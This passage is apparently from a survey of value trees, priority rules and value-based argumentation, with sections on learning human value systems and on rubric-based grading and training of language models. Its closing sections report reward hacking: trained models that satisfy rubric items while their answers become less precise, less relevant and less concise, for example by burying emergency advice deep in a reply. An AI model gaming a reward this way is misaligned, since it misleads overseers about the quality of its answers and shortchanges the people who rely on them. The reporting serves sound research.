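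Treating every value as a separate goal in one list gives Susan and Bob many more orders to choose from. With three possible costs and three destinations, the list has 209,527 settings, compared with 2,523 for a tree that ranks the values of each variable and then the two variables. They can then put the lowest cost first, a good destination second and the remaining costs third.

People have to word their goals carefully, though. If they rank the pairs "€300 or four stars", "€500 or three stars" and "€700 or two stars" in that order, and count the goals met in each pair, a cheap two-star hotel and an expensive four-star hotel both beat a medium-priced three-star one, because each meets a goal in the top pair. If the goals are limits, such as "at most €500" and "at least three stars", instead of exact values, and all of them are counted together, the three hotels tie.

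Splitting variables into levels moves the one-euro problem but doesn't remove it. Raising the price of a journey from €150 to €151 loses a whole goal, as much as two extra hours can. Raising it from €101 to €150 loses nothing. It may seem better to have no fixed levels and simply ignore any difference below €50. But suppose the traveller does this and then chooses by stars:

| Hotel | Cost | Stars |
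|---|---|---|
| A | €500 | 2 |
| B | €540 | 3 |
| C | €580 | 4 |

B beats A and C beats B, because the differences in cost are too small to count. But the €80 difference between A and C is large enough to count, so A beats C, which creates another cycle. Visser's definition requires the ordering in a simple criterion to be transitive, so it excludes this rule.

The traveller can make the jumps smaller by adding more levels, closer together. Visser notes that if all the variables share one scale and every value on it has its own goal, counting the goals is the same as adding up the variables. The spacing of the levels then acts as the weights, so in the journey example a step of €50 counts as much as a step of 2 hours. To choose that spacing sensibly, the traveller has to decide how to trade money against time, which priorities were meant to avoid.

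An experiment reported by Visser gives some evidence that people use priorities anyway. Bonnefon and colleagues tested eight rules for balancing pros and cons. The rule that best predicted people's choices counts the pros and cons at the most important level and moves to the next level only to break a tie. None of the eight was a weighted sum, so the experiment shows that this rule did better than other rules without numbers, but not that people ignore how much they gain or lose.

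## Arguing about what comfort or fun means

Priorities let an agent choose without weights, but they don't help when somebody disputes what one of its goals means. Suppose a program looks for a house for α and recommends the one downtown because it is the most fun. β objects that a street full of bars is no fun. The program and β agree on every attribute of the house, and both may rank fun equally high. To continue the discussion, the program has to explain why it counts a central house as fun, and β needs a way to attack that explanation.

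### Arguments and their audiences

Many computer models of argument build on a framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A group of arguments is *admissible* if its members don't attack each other and the group attacks every outside argument that attacks a member. To find out what it can defend, an agent looks for an admissible group that is as large as possible.

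This suits questions of fact, but people who are deciding what to do can accept each other's arguments and still disagree. In *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) imagine two people travelling to a conference in Paris. Both are right about the facts, but Trevor wants to fly because it is quicker, and Katie wants to take the train because it is more pleasant.

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) handles such cases by labelling each argument with the value it promotes, such as speed or comfort, and letting each audience rank the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's. If Katie ranks comfort above speed, the argument for flying doesn't defeat her argument for the train. Arguments about facts carry the value "truth", which every audience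 must rank first, so the argument that a rail strike has stopped the trains would defeat Katie's argument for taking one.

In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the method to a debate about road deaths. Speed cameras and motorist education would both save lives, but cameras would intrude on privacy and education would cost money. If a government ranks its budget first, then life, then freedom, it should install cameras. If it ranks its budget first, then freedom, then life, it should adopt neither measure. If it ranks life first, the arguments for cameras and for education are equally strong, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon would choose education because it also respects privacy.

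Given an audience's ranking of values, a program can quickly work out which arguments that audience should accept, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Finding out whether *any* ranking would make a particular argument acceptable is harder (NP-complete).

### Labels without reasons

Atkinson and Bench-Capon connect actions with values using a standard pattern of argument: in circumstances R, we should perform action A, to bring about circumstances S, which will realise goal G and promote value V. They list seventeen critical questions that an opponent can ask about such an argument, including whether the goal really promotes the value.

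In the formal version, a valuation function δ specifies whether moving from one state of the world to another promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it unaffected. It takes the two states and the value, and returns a plus, a minus or an equals sign. If β asks why moving downtown promotes fun, the only justification the program can give is that its table lists a plus for that move.

Van der Weide and colleagues criticise this and also point out how large the table is. With m values and n states, someone has to fill in m·n² entries. For α's three objectives, that means 27 entries for three houses and 30,000 for a hundred. However many houses there are, α's own tree needs only two orderings of the three neighbourhoods, one for centrality and one for quietness, and a direction each for price and floor area.

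Atkinson and Bench-Capon later conceded that their agents could disagree about the labels but not justify them. *States, goals and values* replaces the table with rules. A rule might be that a move promotes comfort if the occupants couldn't sleep with the window open before and can afterwards. Each agent can have its own rules, and other agents can challenge them. But the goals in these rules are either met or not met, so a rule that rewards having at least 65 m² gives a move from 60 to 70 m² the same plus as a move from 60 to 100 m².

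They labelled moves instead of states because Trevor and Katie both end up in Paris whether they take the train or the plane, so the state they reach can't explain the difference between the two. Van der Weide and colleagues avoid the problem by including the journey in the outcome.

### Perspectives and influence

In van der Weide and colleagues' model, a *perspective* is an ordering of outcomes by how well they do on one objective. Formally, each perspective p has a preorder ≤ₚ on the outcomes. Comfort, size, fun and costs are perspectives, and so are the agent's overall preferences, which are labelled with the agent's own name, α.

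An *attribute perspective* orders the levels of a single attribute. From the perspective of quietness, downtown is worse than the suburb, which is worse than the village. A strict rule, meaning one without exceptions, extends this ordering to houses, so a house with a better level of the attribute than another is better from that perspective.

Perspectives that no single attribute can measure get their orderings from other perspectives. Perspective p *positively influences* perspective q, written p↑q, if outcomes that are better from p tend to be better from q. It *negatively influences* q, written p↓q, if they tend to be worse. Two rules use these links:

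- If ω₂ is better than ω₁ from p, and p↑q, then presumably ω₂ is better than ω₁ from q.
- If ω₂ is better than ω₁ from p, and p↓q, then presumably ω₁ is better than ω₂ from q.

The village house is larger than the current one, and size positively influences comfort, so presumably the village house is more comfortable. The word "presumably" matters because these rules are *defeasible*: their conclusions hold only until somebody produces a good enough objection. β could object in three ways:

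- It can deny a premise, for instance by showing that the broker measured the floor area wrongly.
- It can argue for the opposite conclusion, for instance that the village house is less comfortable because it has no heating.
- It can point to an exception, for instance that the extra 40 m² is a cellar that floods every winter. Such a house may still be more comfortable, but its size is no longer a reason to think so.

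Van der Weide and colleagues require positive influence to be transitive. If centrality positively influences fun, and fun positively influences α's preferences, then centrality positively influences α's preferences. Transitivity adds no new conclusions about houses, since α could already reach the same conclusions in two steps.

Negative influence, by contrast, must be *antitransitive* in the model: if p↓q and q↓r, then p↓r is false. For example, a bigger discount lowers the costs, and higher costs make a house less attractive to α. If negative influence were transitive, a bigger discount would make a house less attractive. α could then prove both that it prefers the discounted house, by taking the two steps separately, and that it doesn't, by using the direct link from discount to attractiveness. The model also forbids any perspective from influencing itself, because a positive link would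 let an argument prove its own premise and a negative one would make an argument attack itself.

Transitivity is reasonable if "influences" means "gives a reason for", but it fails for tendencies. Remote houses tend to be quiet, and α tends to prefer quiet houses, yet α may dislike most remote houses because its friends live in the centre. Shortcuts that skip intermediate steps also make a debate harder to follow. If α argues directly from centrality to its overall preference, β does not see the step about fun, which it wants to attack.

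Each link is open to question. If β asks why centrality influences fun, α can insert an intermediate perspective, such as how often α would go out with friends. β may then accept that central houses are better for going out but deny that going out is fun. They still disagree about what fun is, but each now knows what the other means by it.

### The current house against the downtown one

Van der Weide and colleagues use the model to compare α's current house with the downtown one. α constructs three arguments:

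| | Costs argument | Fun argument | Comfort argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The downtown house has the higher price | Downtown is more central than the suburb | The suburb is quieter than downtown |
| Link to the objective | Price ↑ costs | Centrality ↑ fun | Quietness ↑ comfort |
| Presumably | The downtown house costs more | The downtown house is more fun | The current house is more comfortable |
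| Link to α | Costs ↓ α | Fun ↑ α | Comfort ↑ α |
| Presumably | α prefers to stay | α prefers downtown | α prefers to stay |

The fun argument and the costs argument attack each other because their conclusions conflict. The same goes for the fun argument and the comfort argument.

α ranks costs above fun and fun above comfort. To decide whether an attack succeeds, it ignores the perspectives that both arguments use and compares the rest. The attack fails if the argument under attack uses a perspective that α ranks above all of the attacker's remaining ones. (This also requires a place in the ranking for sub-objectives such as centrality. Suppose α ranks none of them above the objective it belongs to.) The result follows in four steps:

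1. Costs rank above fun, so the costs argument defeats the fun argument and not the other way round.
2. Fun ranks above comfort, so the fun argument defeats the comfort argument and not the other way round.
3. Nothing defeats the costs argument, so α accepts it and rejects the fun argument.
4. The only argument that defeated the comfort argument is now gone, so α accepts the comfort argument too.

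α is therefore justified in preferring its current house to the downtown one, and it can give two reasons. The number of reasons made no difference, because the costs argument would have won alone. If fun had ranked first, the downtown house would have won with one argument against two.

The model doesn't count arguments, so double counting doesn't affect it. If α's tree contained both quietness and distance from the motorway, α would get two arguments from the same fact, but together they would be no stronger than the stronger one. The drawback is that several independent reasons also can't combine to outweigh a more important one.

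Van der Weide and colleagues compare only this pair, but the other comparisons work the same way. On costs, the current house beats the village house, which beats the downtown house. α thus ranks the houses in the same order as its weighted sum did, but only because that is also their order on costs.

### From perspectives to goals

If α visits more brokers, constructing arguments about every pair of houses will take a long time. Van der Weide and colleagues suggest that α first derive goals, which it can check quickly for each new house. A goal here is a set of levels of one attribute that the agent considers satisfactory. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, the economist who argued that people look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one.

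α can justify a goal in two ways. If it *optimises*, it finds the best level it can achieve and accepts only that level or better. If it *satisfices*, it picks a level that is achievable and good enough, and accepts anything from there up. α's four goals are:

- *At least 60 m².* Its current house is this size, and α doesn't feel strongly about having more.
- *At most $200,000.* This is the most it can borrow.
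- *Downtown.* It cares a lot about centrality, so it optimises.
- *Suburb or village.* It cares less about quiet, so the quietness of its present neighbourhood will do.

No house can meet both of the last two goals. Since α ranks fun above comfort, it gives priority to living downtown.

Other agents can also dispute a goal. They can object to an optimising goal because α is too unlikely to achieve it, or because achieving it would require too much for something α cares little about. They can object to a satisficing goal because it is too easy, or because the perspective behind it is important enough that α should aim higher. Van der Weide and colleagues leave open how α should defend a level as satisfactory, though they mention several possible standards, such as improving on the present situation or doing better than others.

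The goals save time by discarding information, and α may need some of it:

| House | At least 60 m² | At most $200,000 | Downtown | Suburb or village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Village | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Downtown | no | no | yes | no |

The current house and the village house meet exactly the same goals, although one costs $190,000 more than the other and α's arguments clearly favoured staying. It seems best to use the goals to draw up a shortlist and the arguments to choose from it.

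### A house for one dollar

Even if the owner of the village house cut the price from $190,000 to one dollar, α would stay where it is. The village house is bigger, quieter and more central than α's current one, but staying would still be a dollar cheaper, so α could construct the costs argument. Because costs rank first, this argument would defeat any argument α could make from fun or comfort.

The weighted sum is 0.82 for the village house at this price and 0.564 for the current house. By this measure, α should buy the village house at any price below about $113,000, which is what its advantages are worth to α on that scale.

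Van der Weide and colleagues propose using distances between attribute levels to prevent such "weird results". This would help only if α could also compare distances across attributes, for example by saying whether a step of $1 is smaller than the step from suburb to village. α would then have most of what it needs for a value function, but it would have had to answer the questions that the model was meant to let it avoid.

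A simpler repair would use the exceptions that defeasible rules already allow. β could object that a saving of less than $1,000 is no reason to prefer a house. This would handle the one-dollar case, but α's preferences could then form a cycle, like those of the traveller who ignored price differences below €50.

The problem may be the ranking rather than the model. Somebody who says that costs matter more than fun is probably thinking of houses whose prices differ by tens of thousands of dollars. As with weights, a statement about importance means little without a range. The broker's original prices ran from $0 to $220,000, and over that range "costs first" led α to a sensible choice. A program that stores the ranking without the range will still apply it when prices differ by one dollar.

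### How strong is an argument?

The house-buying model puts all perspectives in a single ranking. *Multi-Criteria Argument Selection In Persuasion Dialogues* (Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, 2011) makes a perspective's importance relative to the one above it, so quietness can be more important than size *for comfort*. An argument's strength depends on how important its last link is for the perspective in its conclusion. The designer can also leave two perspectives unranked. Conflicting arguments from them are then equally defensible, and the agent may have no answer.

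Van der Weide and colleagues apply their approach to an agent that has to decide what to say in a debate. A teaching program, for example, might be designed to be persuasive and friendly, where being friendly means attacking few of the student's arguments and reusing the student's own premises. Few designers could put a number on how much more persuasiveness matters than friendliness. Van der Weide and colleagues still recommend using numbers whenever a designer can choose them non-arbitrarily, because the agent can then rank every pair of options and needs less computation.

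This version adds a rule for ties: if two options are equally good from p, and p influences q, then presumably they are equally good from q. The rule can make α indifferent between two houses with the same price, even if one is far more fun. α can argue that the houses are equally good on costs and therefore equally good overall. This argument defeats the argument for the more enjoyable house because costs are more important than fun. In an ordinary lexicographic order, fun would break the tie. α could restore that behaviour by applying the tie rule only when no perspective favours either house.

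*Arguing to Motivate Decisions*, Van der Weide's doctoral thesis (2011), goes further by letting people argue about how strong an argument is. Its main example is a training game in which a student plays a fire commander. A factory that stores toxic chemicals is burning with people trapped inside, and the student has to consider the victims, the fire crew, the neighbours and the environment. The program can argue that one course of action is better than another and give reasons why one of its arguments is stronger than another. The student can dispute both. The thesis also discusses *accrual*, the combining of several arguments for the same conclusion, which would let fun and comfort be weighed together against costs. But if arguments add to each other's strength, a fact that supports two of them could be counted twice.

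For the one-dollar house, a debate about strength lets β say that the costs argument is weak because the saving is so small. Whether α should accept this still depends on how small a saving must be to make the argument weak, and an ordering of prices doesn't contain that information.

### When the situation changes

In these models α has one tree and one ranking, whatever the circumstances. Yet what promotes a value will vary from one situation to another if the value applies in all of them. Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, a survey of the field, report that van der Weide's thesis distinguishes values from norms and attitudes partly because values apply across situations, while norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions or situations. For example, a central house may be fun in summer but not during the football season, when it is loud.

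McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues add such changes to van der Weide's hierarchy in *CAVA* ("contextual argumentation for value-based assessment", 2026). Its *features* are attributes, its *values* are objectives, and a *root value* sits at the top of the tree. For each option, the model records the resulting state of every feature. CAVA uses "perspective" more broadly than van der Weide does. Some of its perspectives rank the states of a feature, as an attribute perspective does, and others rank the features or values that influence the same value.

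A *context* lists conditions and the changes to make when all the conditions hold. The changes can add or remove values, features, options, links and priorities, and can alter what an option leads to. A default context has no conditions and is always active. If two active contexts conflict, the more specific one prevails. A context is more specific than another if its conditions include all of the other's and at least one more.

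McKinlay and colleagues illustrate this with a garden sprinkler. It has two values, *functioning*, which means keeping the garden watered, and *conservation*, which means not wasting water. By default, functioning has priority. Each option gives rise to one argument per value:

| Argument | Result in dry weather | Acceptable? | Result in rain | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, for functioning | wet garden | yes | wet garden | yes |
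| Off, for functioning | dry garden | no | wet garden | yes |
| On, for conservation | uses water | no | uses water | no |
| Off, for conservation | uses no water | no | uses no water | yes |

In CAVA, an argument is acceptable if it attacks every argument that attacks it. In dry weather, a wet garden is better than a dry one, so under functioning the argument for switching the sprinkler on defeats the argument for leaving it off. Under conservation, the argument for leaving it off wins in the same way, but it then loses to the argument for switching it on because functioning has priority. The argument for switching it on is therefore the only acceptable one, and the sprinkler comes on.

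In the rain context, the garden gets wet even with the sprinkler off, and functioning loses its priority. Three arguments are acceptable, one for switching on and two for staying off. CAVA checks whether each option can match the other's acceptable arguments. Staying off also gives a wet garden, so it matches the argument for switching on, but switching on uses water and can't match the arguments for staying off. The sprinkler therefore stays off. McKinlay and colleagues call staying off *sceptically acceptable* and switching on only *credulously acceptable*, meaning that at least one acceptable argument supports it.

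The designer has to make both changes. Suppose the designer recorded in the rain context that the garden gets wet anyway but left the priority in place. The two arguments from functioning would both be acceptable and would still defeat the argument for saving water. Each option could then match the other, so CAVA would have no reason to keep the sprinkler off in the rain. Van der Weide's tie rule has the same problem. When the options tie on the more important value, the less important one should decide between them, but the arguments from the more important value have already defeated its arguments.

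CAVA doesn't solve the one-dollar case either. When costs rank first, the argument that staying is cheaper defeats every argument for the village house, however small the saving. A designer could add a context that ranks costs last when the prices are close, but would again have to specify how close.

Conflicts between contexts can also leave the model without an answer. Suppose a drought context ranks conservation first and a context for new seedlings ranks functioning first. If there are seedlings during a drought, neither context is more specific than the other, so they can't both enter the model. Two priority orders count as a conflict even if they merely differ and could easily be combined into one longer list. McKinlay and colleagues leave merging them for later work. They also have not yet built the system in software, extended it to several agents who negotiate over their values,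 or let an agent settle for a good-enough option, as α did when it accepted 60 m².

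## Value trees in artificial agents

The sprinkler in CAVA can choose between watering and saving water only because a designer wrote down what each means. The most direct way to give an artificial agent a value tree is to write it by hand, but researchers have also had programs learn trees from people's choices. Developers of language models use *rubrics*, which list what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth.

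Most research on aligning AI with human values doesn't seem to use value trees. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most don't define values. They rely heavily on preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person likes better. The sample leans towards that approach because Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. A preference doesn't include the reason for it, so a program that stores only α's choice of the village house has no basis for judging a house that offers just the quiet or just the space.

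### Trees that designers write

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) calls objectives "values" and arranges them in a *value taxonomy*. An abstract value such as fairness is at the top, with narrower concepts below it. The bottom level consists of *properties*, statements a program can check against the state of the world. A concept may have several parents. For example, "equal treatment" falls under both social justice and equality. Each node has an importance, which in the paper's examples ranges from −1 for a value people oppose to 1 for one they fully support.

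Their main example is uHelp, an app through which people ask others in their social network for help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. A community that supports older people found this unsuitable, because the older people mostly ask for help and don't volunteer. There, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. In simplified form, the taxonomy that covers both communities looks like this:

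- Fairness
  - Balanced give and take
    - p₁: members' requests are in proportion to their offers of help
    - p₂: members' requests are in proportion to the times they were chosen to help
  - Balanced division of labour
    - p₃: tasks are spread evenly over the volunteers

Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app started with p₂ and that p₁ came later, after some members had repeatedly volunteered without being chosen and the app had stopped them from asking for help.

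People rarely want to rate every node, so a program fills in the missing ratings. In the simplest version, a parent's importance is the average of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno argue that a parent's importance should lie between that of its least important child and that of its most important one, as an average always does. In an ordinary value tree, by contrast, a parent's overall weight is the sum of its children's overall weights.

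To compute how well some behaviour fits the taxonomy, the program goes back to the bottom. If I(p) is the importance of property p and s(p) is the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, the alignment over n properties is

A = (1/n) Σ I(p) × s(p)

In their example, a community satisfies p₁ to degree 0.5 and p₃ to degree 0.9, and the importances are 1 and 0.5. The alignment is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475.

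When the context changes, the importances change but the nodes stay the same. Osman and d'Inverno give p₁ and p₃ importances of 0.8 and 0.7 for the single mothers, and 0 and 0.9 for the older people's community. Suppose the app could run on either of two sets of rules, one that uses a rota to spread the tasks and one that limits how often people can ask for help. The degrees of satisfaction in the table are illustrative.

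| Rules | Satisfies p₁ | Satisfies p₃ | Alignment, single mothers | Alignment, older people's community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rota | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.515 | 0.81 |
| Limit on requests | 1 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.45 |

The single mothers should choose the limit and the other community should choose the rota, even though both use the same taxonomy and agree on what each set of rules does.

Scores can be compared within a column but not across columns, because the formula divides by the number of properties instead of their total importance. Perfect behaviour would therefore score 0.75 for the single mothers and 0.9 for the other community. Counting properties with an importance of zero also changes the scores. Osman and d'Inverno remove these properties from the diagram, and describe this as an optional step that makes the taxonomy easier to read. But if p₂ stayed in the single mothers' formula,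 the rota's score would fall from 0.515 to 0.343. Dividing by the total importance would solve both problems and turn the formula into an ordinary additive value function.

The concepts between fairness and the properties play no part in the final score. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a machine may need only the properties, but defend the rest of the taxonomy as a help to people discussing what fairness should mean. That discussion is useful because the taxonomy's links show only that one concept is more general than another, which leaves open whether balanced give and take is a part of fairness or a kind of it. The single mothers want both branches, so for them the branches are parts of fairness. For the other community, balanced give and take is someone else's kind of fairness, so counting it would lower the score for failing to meet a standard that community does not hold. Setting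 its importance to zero prevents this, but someone has to notice the need to do so.

The labels also help readers find errors in the formulas, as the published example shows. Its formula for p₁ requires the ratio of requests to offers to be *greater* than 1, which is the opposite of the description in words. The formula for p₁'s degree of satisfaction has the same error, so a community whose members ask for far more than they offer would get the highest score for give and take. A human reader can catch this by comparing the formula with the label above it, but a program that calculates alignment from the properties would report a high score.

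Designers can also rank values instead of weighting them. In *Practical reasoning using values*, Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues (2019) describe policy-makers who want farmers to use water better and who care about economic development, environmental protection and workers' well-being. For each value, the designer combines several indicators into an index, such as salaries, housing and transport for well-being, and decides what level is satisfactory. Each of the three values is then either satisfactory or not, which gives eight possible states of the region. When an action such as subsidising fertiliser promotes one value at the expense of another, the agent consults a partial order of the values. Teze and colleagues chose an order because they don't assume that the values share a common scale. But someone still has to weight indicators such as housing and salaries against each other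 to construct the well-being index.

### Learning what a value means and how much it counts

A program that learns a value tree has to determine what each value means in observable features and how much weight it has. In an additive value function, choices alone can't separate the two, because doubling every score on one value and halving that value's weight leaves all the totals the same.

Andrés Holgado-Sánchez, Sascha Ossowski and their colleagues therefore use two kinds of data. They learn what a value means, which they call its *grounding*, from judgements about one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more comfortable. They then learn the values' weights from overall choices.

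Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, tried this on real choices by 388 train travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller chose nine times between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. The program had to learn one grounding for everybody, sort the travellers into groups and find a set of weights for each group. With three groups, the results were as follows, averaged over ten runs:

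| Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups make some sense. The program had no information about why people were travelling, yet 23% of the time-savers were on business, compared with 9% of all travellers, and 16% of the money-savers were going shopping, compared with 8% of all travellers.

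The large weight on comfort is harder to believe. The researchers generated the comfort judgements themselves, without asking the travellers what comfort meant to them. Their rule was that a route is more comfortable if it has both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of comparisons where neither route was better on both counts, the program could rank either one as more comfortable. When it fitted a single set of weights to all 388 people, it put 0.99 on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it exploited the open cases. If so, it rated routes as comfortable because people had chosen them, and the weight is poor evidence that Swiss travellers care about comfort above all.

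Settling what the values mean before looking for the weights can fail, as a small example from the paper's appendix shows, recast here with trains. Train A is fast and expensive, train C is slow and cheap, and train B is in between on both. A traveller likes A best, then C, then B. A scores 1 for speed and 0 for price, and C scores the reverse.

- If B scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for price give A 0.6, C 0.4 and B 0.3, which is the right order.
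- If B scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for price, its total always lies between the totals of A and C, whatever the weights, so B can never come last.

Both sets of scores rank the trains correctly on speed and on price, so judgements such as "this one is cheaper" can't be used to choose between them. A program that settles the scores first may therefore pick the set that no weights will fit. On the Swiss data, the two-step method reproduced 75.0% of choices with a single set of weights, while adjusting meanings and weights together reproduced 80.7%. But the joint method fits better because it can change the meaning of a value to suit the choices, and this seems to have distorted the meaning it learned for comfort.

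Using the tree also reduces accuracy somewhat. A program that scored routes directly from their features, without any values, reproduced about 96% of the choices. Its scores agreed with the researchers' definitions of the three values only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of a few simple values. A flexible program may also have memorised some of the choices, in which case the real difference in accuracy is smaller.

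### When the weights can't be recovered

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove part of the ambiguity by asking for more than a ranking. An expert who compares two courses of action on one value gives a number y between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that they are equally good. The program interprets it as

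log(y / (1 − y)) = A(first) − A(second)

where A is an option's score on that value. An answer of 0.73 therefore means that the first is better by about one unit. If a chain of comparisons connects all the options, the answers fix every score except for a constant added to all of them, which can't affect any choice. Scores for train B of 0.3 and 0.7 would no longer be interchangeable. The method does require experts to judge how *much* more comfortable one route is than another, the kind of question that Machina said he wouldn't understand. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that ratings on a simple scale could replace the exact numbers.

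They tested the method on simulated agents whose real weights they knew. In one simulation, firefighters in a burning high-rise have to balance professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving lives above all else. The program first learned the two values from comparisons, then inferred each firefighter's weights from their behavior. It recovered every weight to within 0.002.

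The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network. Drivers chose routes by fuel consumption, comfort and travel time. The program learned to predict their routes perfectly, but often got the weights wrong. For one type of driver, the results were:

| | Fuel | Comfort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This driver doesn't care about fuel. But roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares a little about both takes the same routes as one who cares only about time. With the learned weights, the program still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between randomly chosen pairs of routes.

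The error hardly matters for predicting traffic on the same roads, but it would matter if a new road let drivers save time by burning more fuel. A program can estimate the two weights separately only from choices in which fuel and time conflict, so it has to find such choices or ask about hypothetical ones. The simulated drivers were also unusually easy to learn from because they followed a weighted sum exactly, which people may not do.

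A learned tree can also match people's judgements and still be unsafe to optimise. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a society of 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights. One program learned the values and weights from a fixed collection of comparisons. On new comparisons, it matched 91.5% of the firefighters' overall preferences and about 86% of their judgements on each value. But when the researchers trained an artificial firefighter to act on what the program had learned, it scored zero on their measure of performance, the area that its policies covered on a graph of the two values.

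A second program kept asking the simulated people about the artificial firefighter's current behaviour. It matched 96.8% of overall preferences, and the area was 39.0, close to the 40.5 that an agent achieved with the true values. The first program's errors were probably concentrated in situations that its comparisons seldom covered but that optimisation tended to lead the agent into, like the misprints in the house listings. Asking about the agent's actual behaviour corrects such errors once the agent has reached them.

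In a harder task, a simulated car had to balance reaching its destination, keeping pedestrians safe and avoiding bumpy areas for comfort. The better program matched about 88% of judgements on each of the first two values but only 75% on comfort. It also sorted the people into four to six groups, although they had 14 different sets of weights.

### Trees that only sort values

Some hierarchies of values look like value trees but can't be used to evaluate anything. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 308,210 conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025. They used a language model to name the values Claude's answers expressed, such as "thoroughness" or "patient autonomy", and collected 3,307. A clustering program then grouped similar names into 266 clusters, those into 26 larger ones, and those into five categories: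 practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values.

A line in this hierarchy means that two values have similar names, not that one is part of the other or a means to it. "Patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" are similar names, but respecting a patient's wishes doesn't give a team more autonomy. The bottom level also consists of names, whereas a value tree would end in attributes. An agent can't use the hierarchy to decide which of two answers respects a patient's autonomy more.

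The hierarchy gives the frequency of each value, not its weight. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "transparency" in 17.4%. These figures depend partly on what people asked about. "Healthy boundaries", for instance, turned up especially often in relationship advice, and would become rarer if fewer people wanted such advice, even if the models' priorities stayed the same. Conflicts are more informative because they show which of two values the model put first. In 3% of conversations, Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted, typically by putting the prevention of harm ahead of something like rule-breaking.

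Huang and colleagues built the hierarchy to describe what the models do. Its rare, undesirable values helped them find conversations in which users had probably got around the models' safeguards. A designer could also use the hierarchy as a master list to check a value tree for missing objectives.

### Rubrics

OpenAI released two tests of language models in 2025 that grade answers with something close to a value tree. PaperBench asks a model to reproduce the results of recent machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has its own tree, which the test's developers wrote with the paper's authors. The overall objective, replicating the paper, splits into smaller and smaller requirements until each can be marked as met or not met. A node's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, so the total is

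S = Σ Wⱼsⱼ

where sⱼ is 1 if the work meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't, and Wⱼ is the requirement's overall weight in the tree.

Suppose a small tree gives two-thirds of the weight to the code, divided equally between two requirements, and one-third to matching the published results. A model that writes all the code but doesn't match the results scores 0.67, and so does one that reports matching results with half of the code missing. A human examiner would want to know where the second model's results came from, but the rubric, like any additive function, gives each item the same value regardless of the others.

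HealthBench grades answers to questions about health. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations and gave them points, which are negative for things an answer shouldn't do. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive points available. Suppose somebody describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the criteria are:

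- Tells the person to call an ambulance: +10
- Explains the likely cause: +6
- Asks how long the symptoms have lasted: +4
- Suggests waiting until morning: −8

An answer that only tells the person to call an ambulance scores 10/20 = 0.5. So does an answer that explains the cause and asks about the symptoms but never mentions an ambulance. If calling an ambulance should always take priority, that item must be worth more points than all the other positive items combined, as in any weighted sum that represents a strict priority.

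These examples are extreme, and a test can be informative even if its scores are sometimes unfair. Grading a model's answers is like using a rough attribute to compare three houses, whereas training a model to maximise the score is more like searching thousands of listings for the one that scores highest on that attribute.

### Training on rubrics

In rubric-based training, a model writes answers, another language model judges them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The reward in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) is typical. Like PaperBench's score, it is a weighted average of yes-or-no items. If all the weights are positive, adding a sentence to an answer can raise its score, and can lower it only by making the judge reject an item it had accepted. Training therefore favors answers that mention everything that might be in the rubric.

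Experiments in medicine suggest that models do learn this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after such training, using three leading language models of the time as judges. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't, so the two verdicts must have conflicted on at least 64% of prompts. The trained model had learned to meet the listed criteria while getting worse at things the rubric didn't list, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

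*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical consultations, in models of two sizes and in every repetition of the training. When judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs and another in nearly all of them. In one of the trained model's answers, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared two thousand characters in. An additive rubric gives full marks for that advice wherever it appears, but the advice is worth much less to a frightened reader at the end than at the beginning. A different training method with the same reward did just as much damage, so the reward seems to be the cause.

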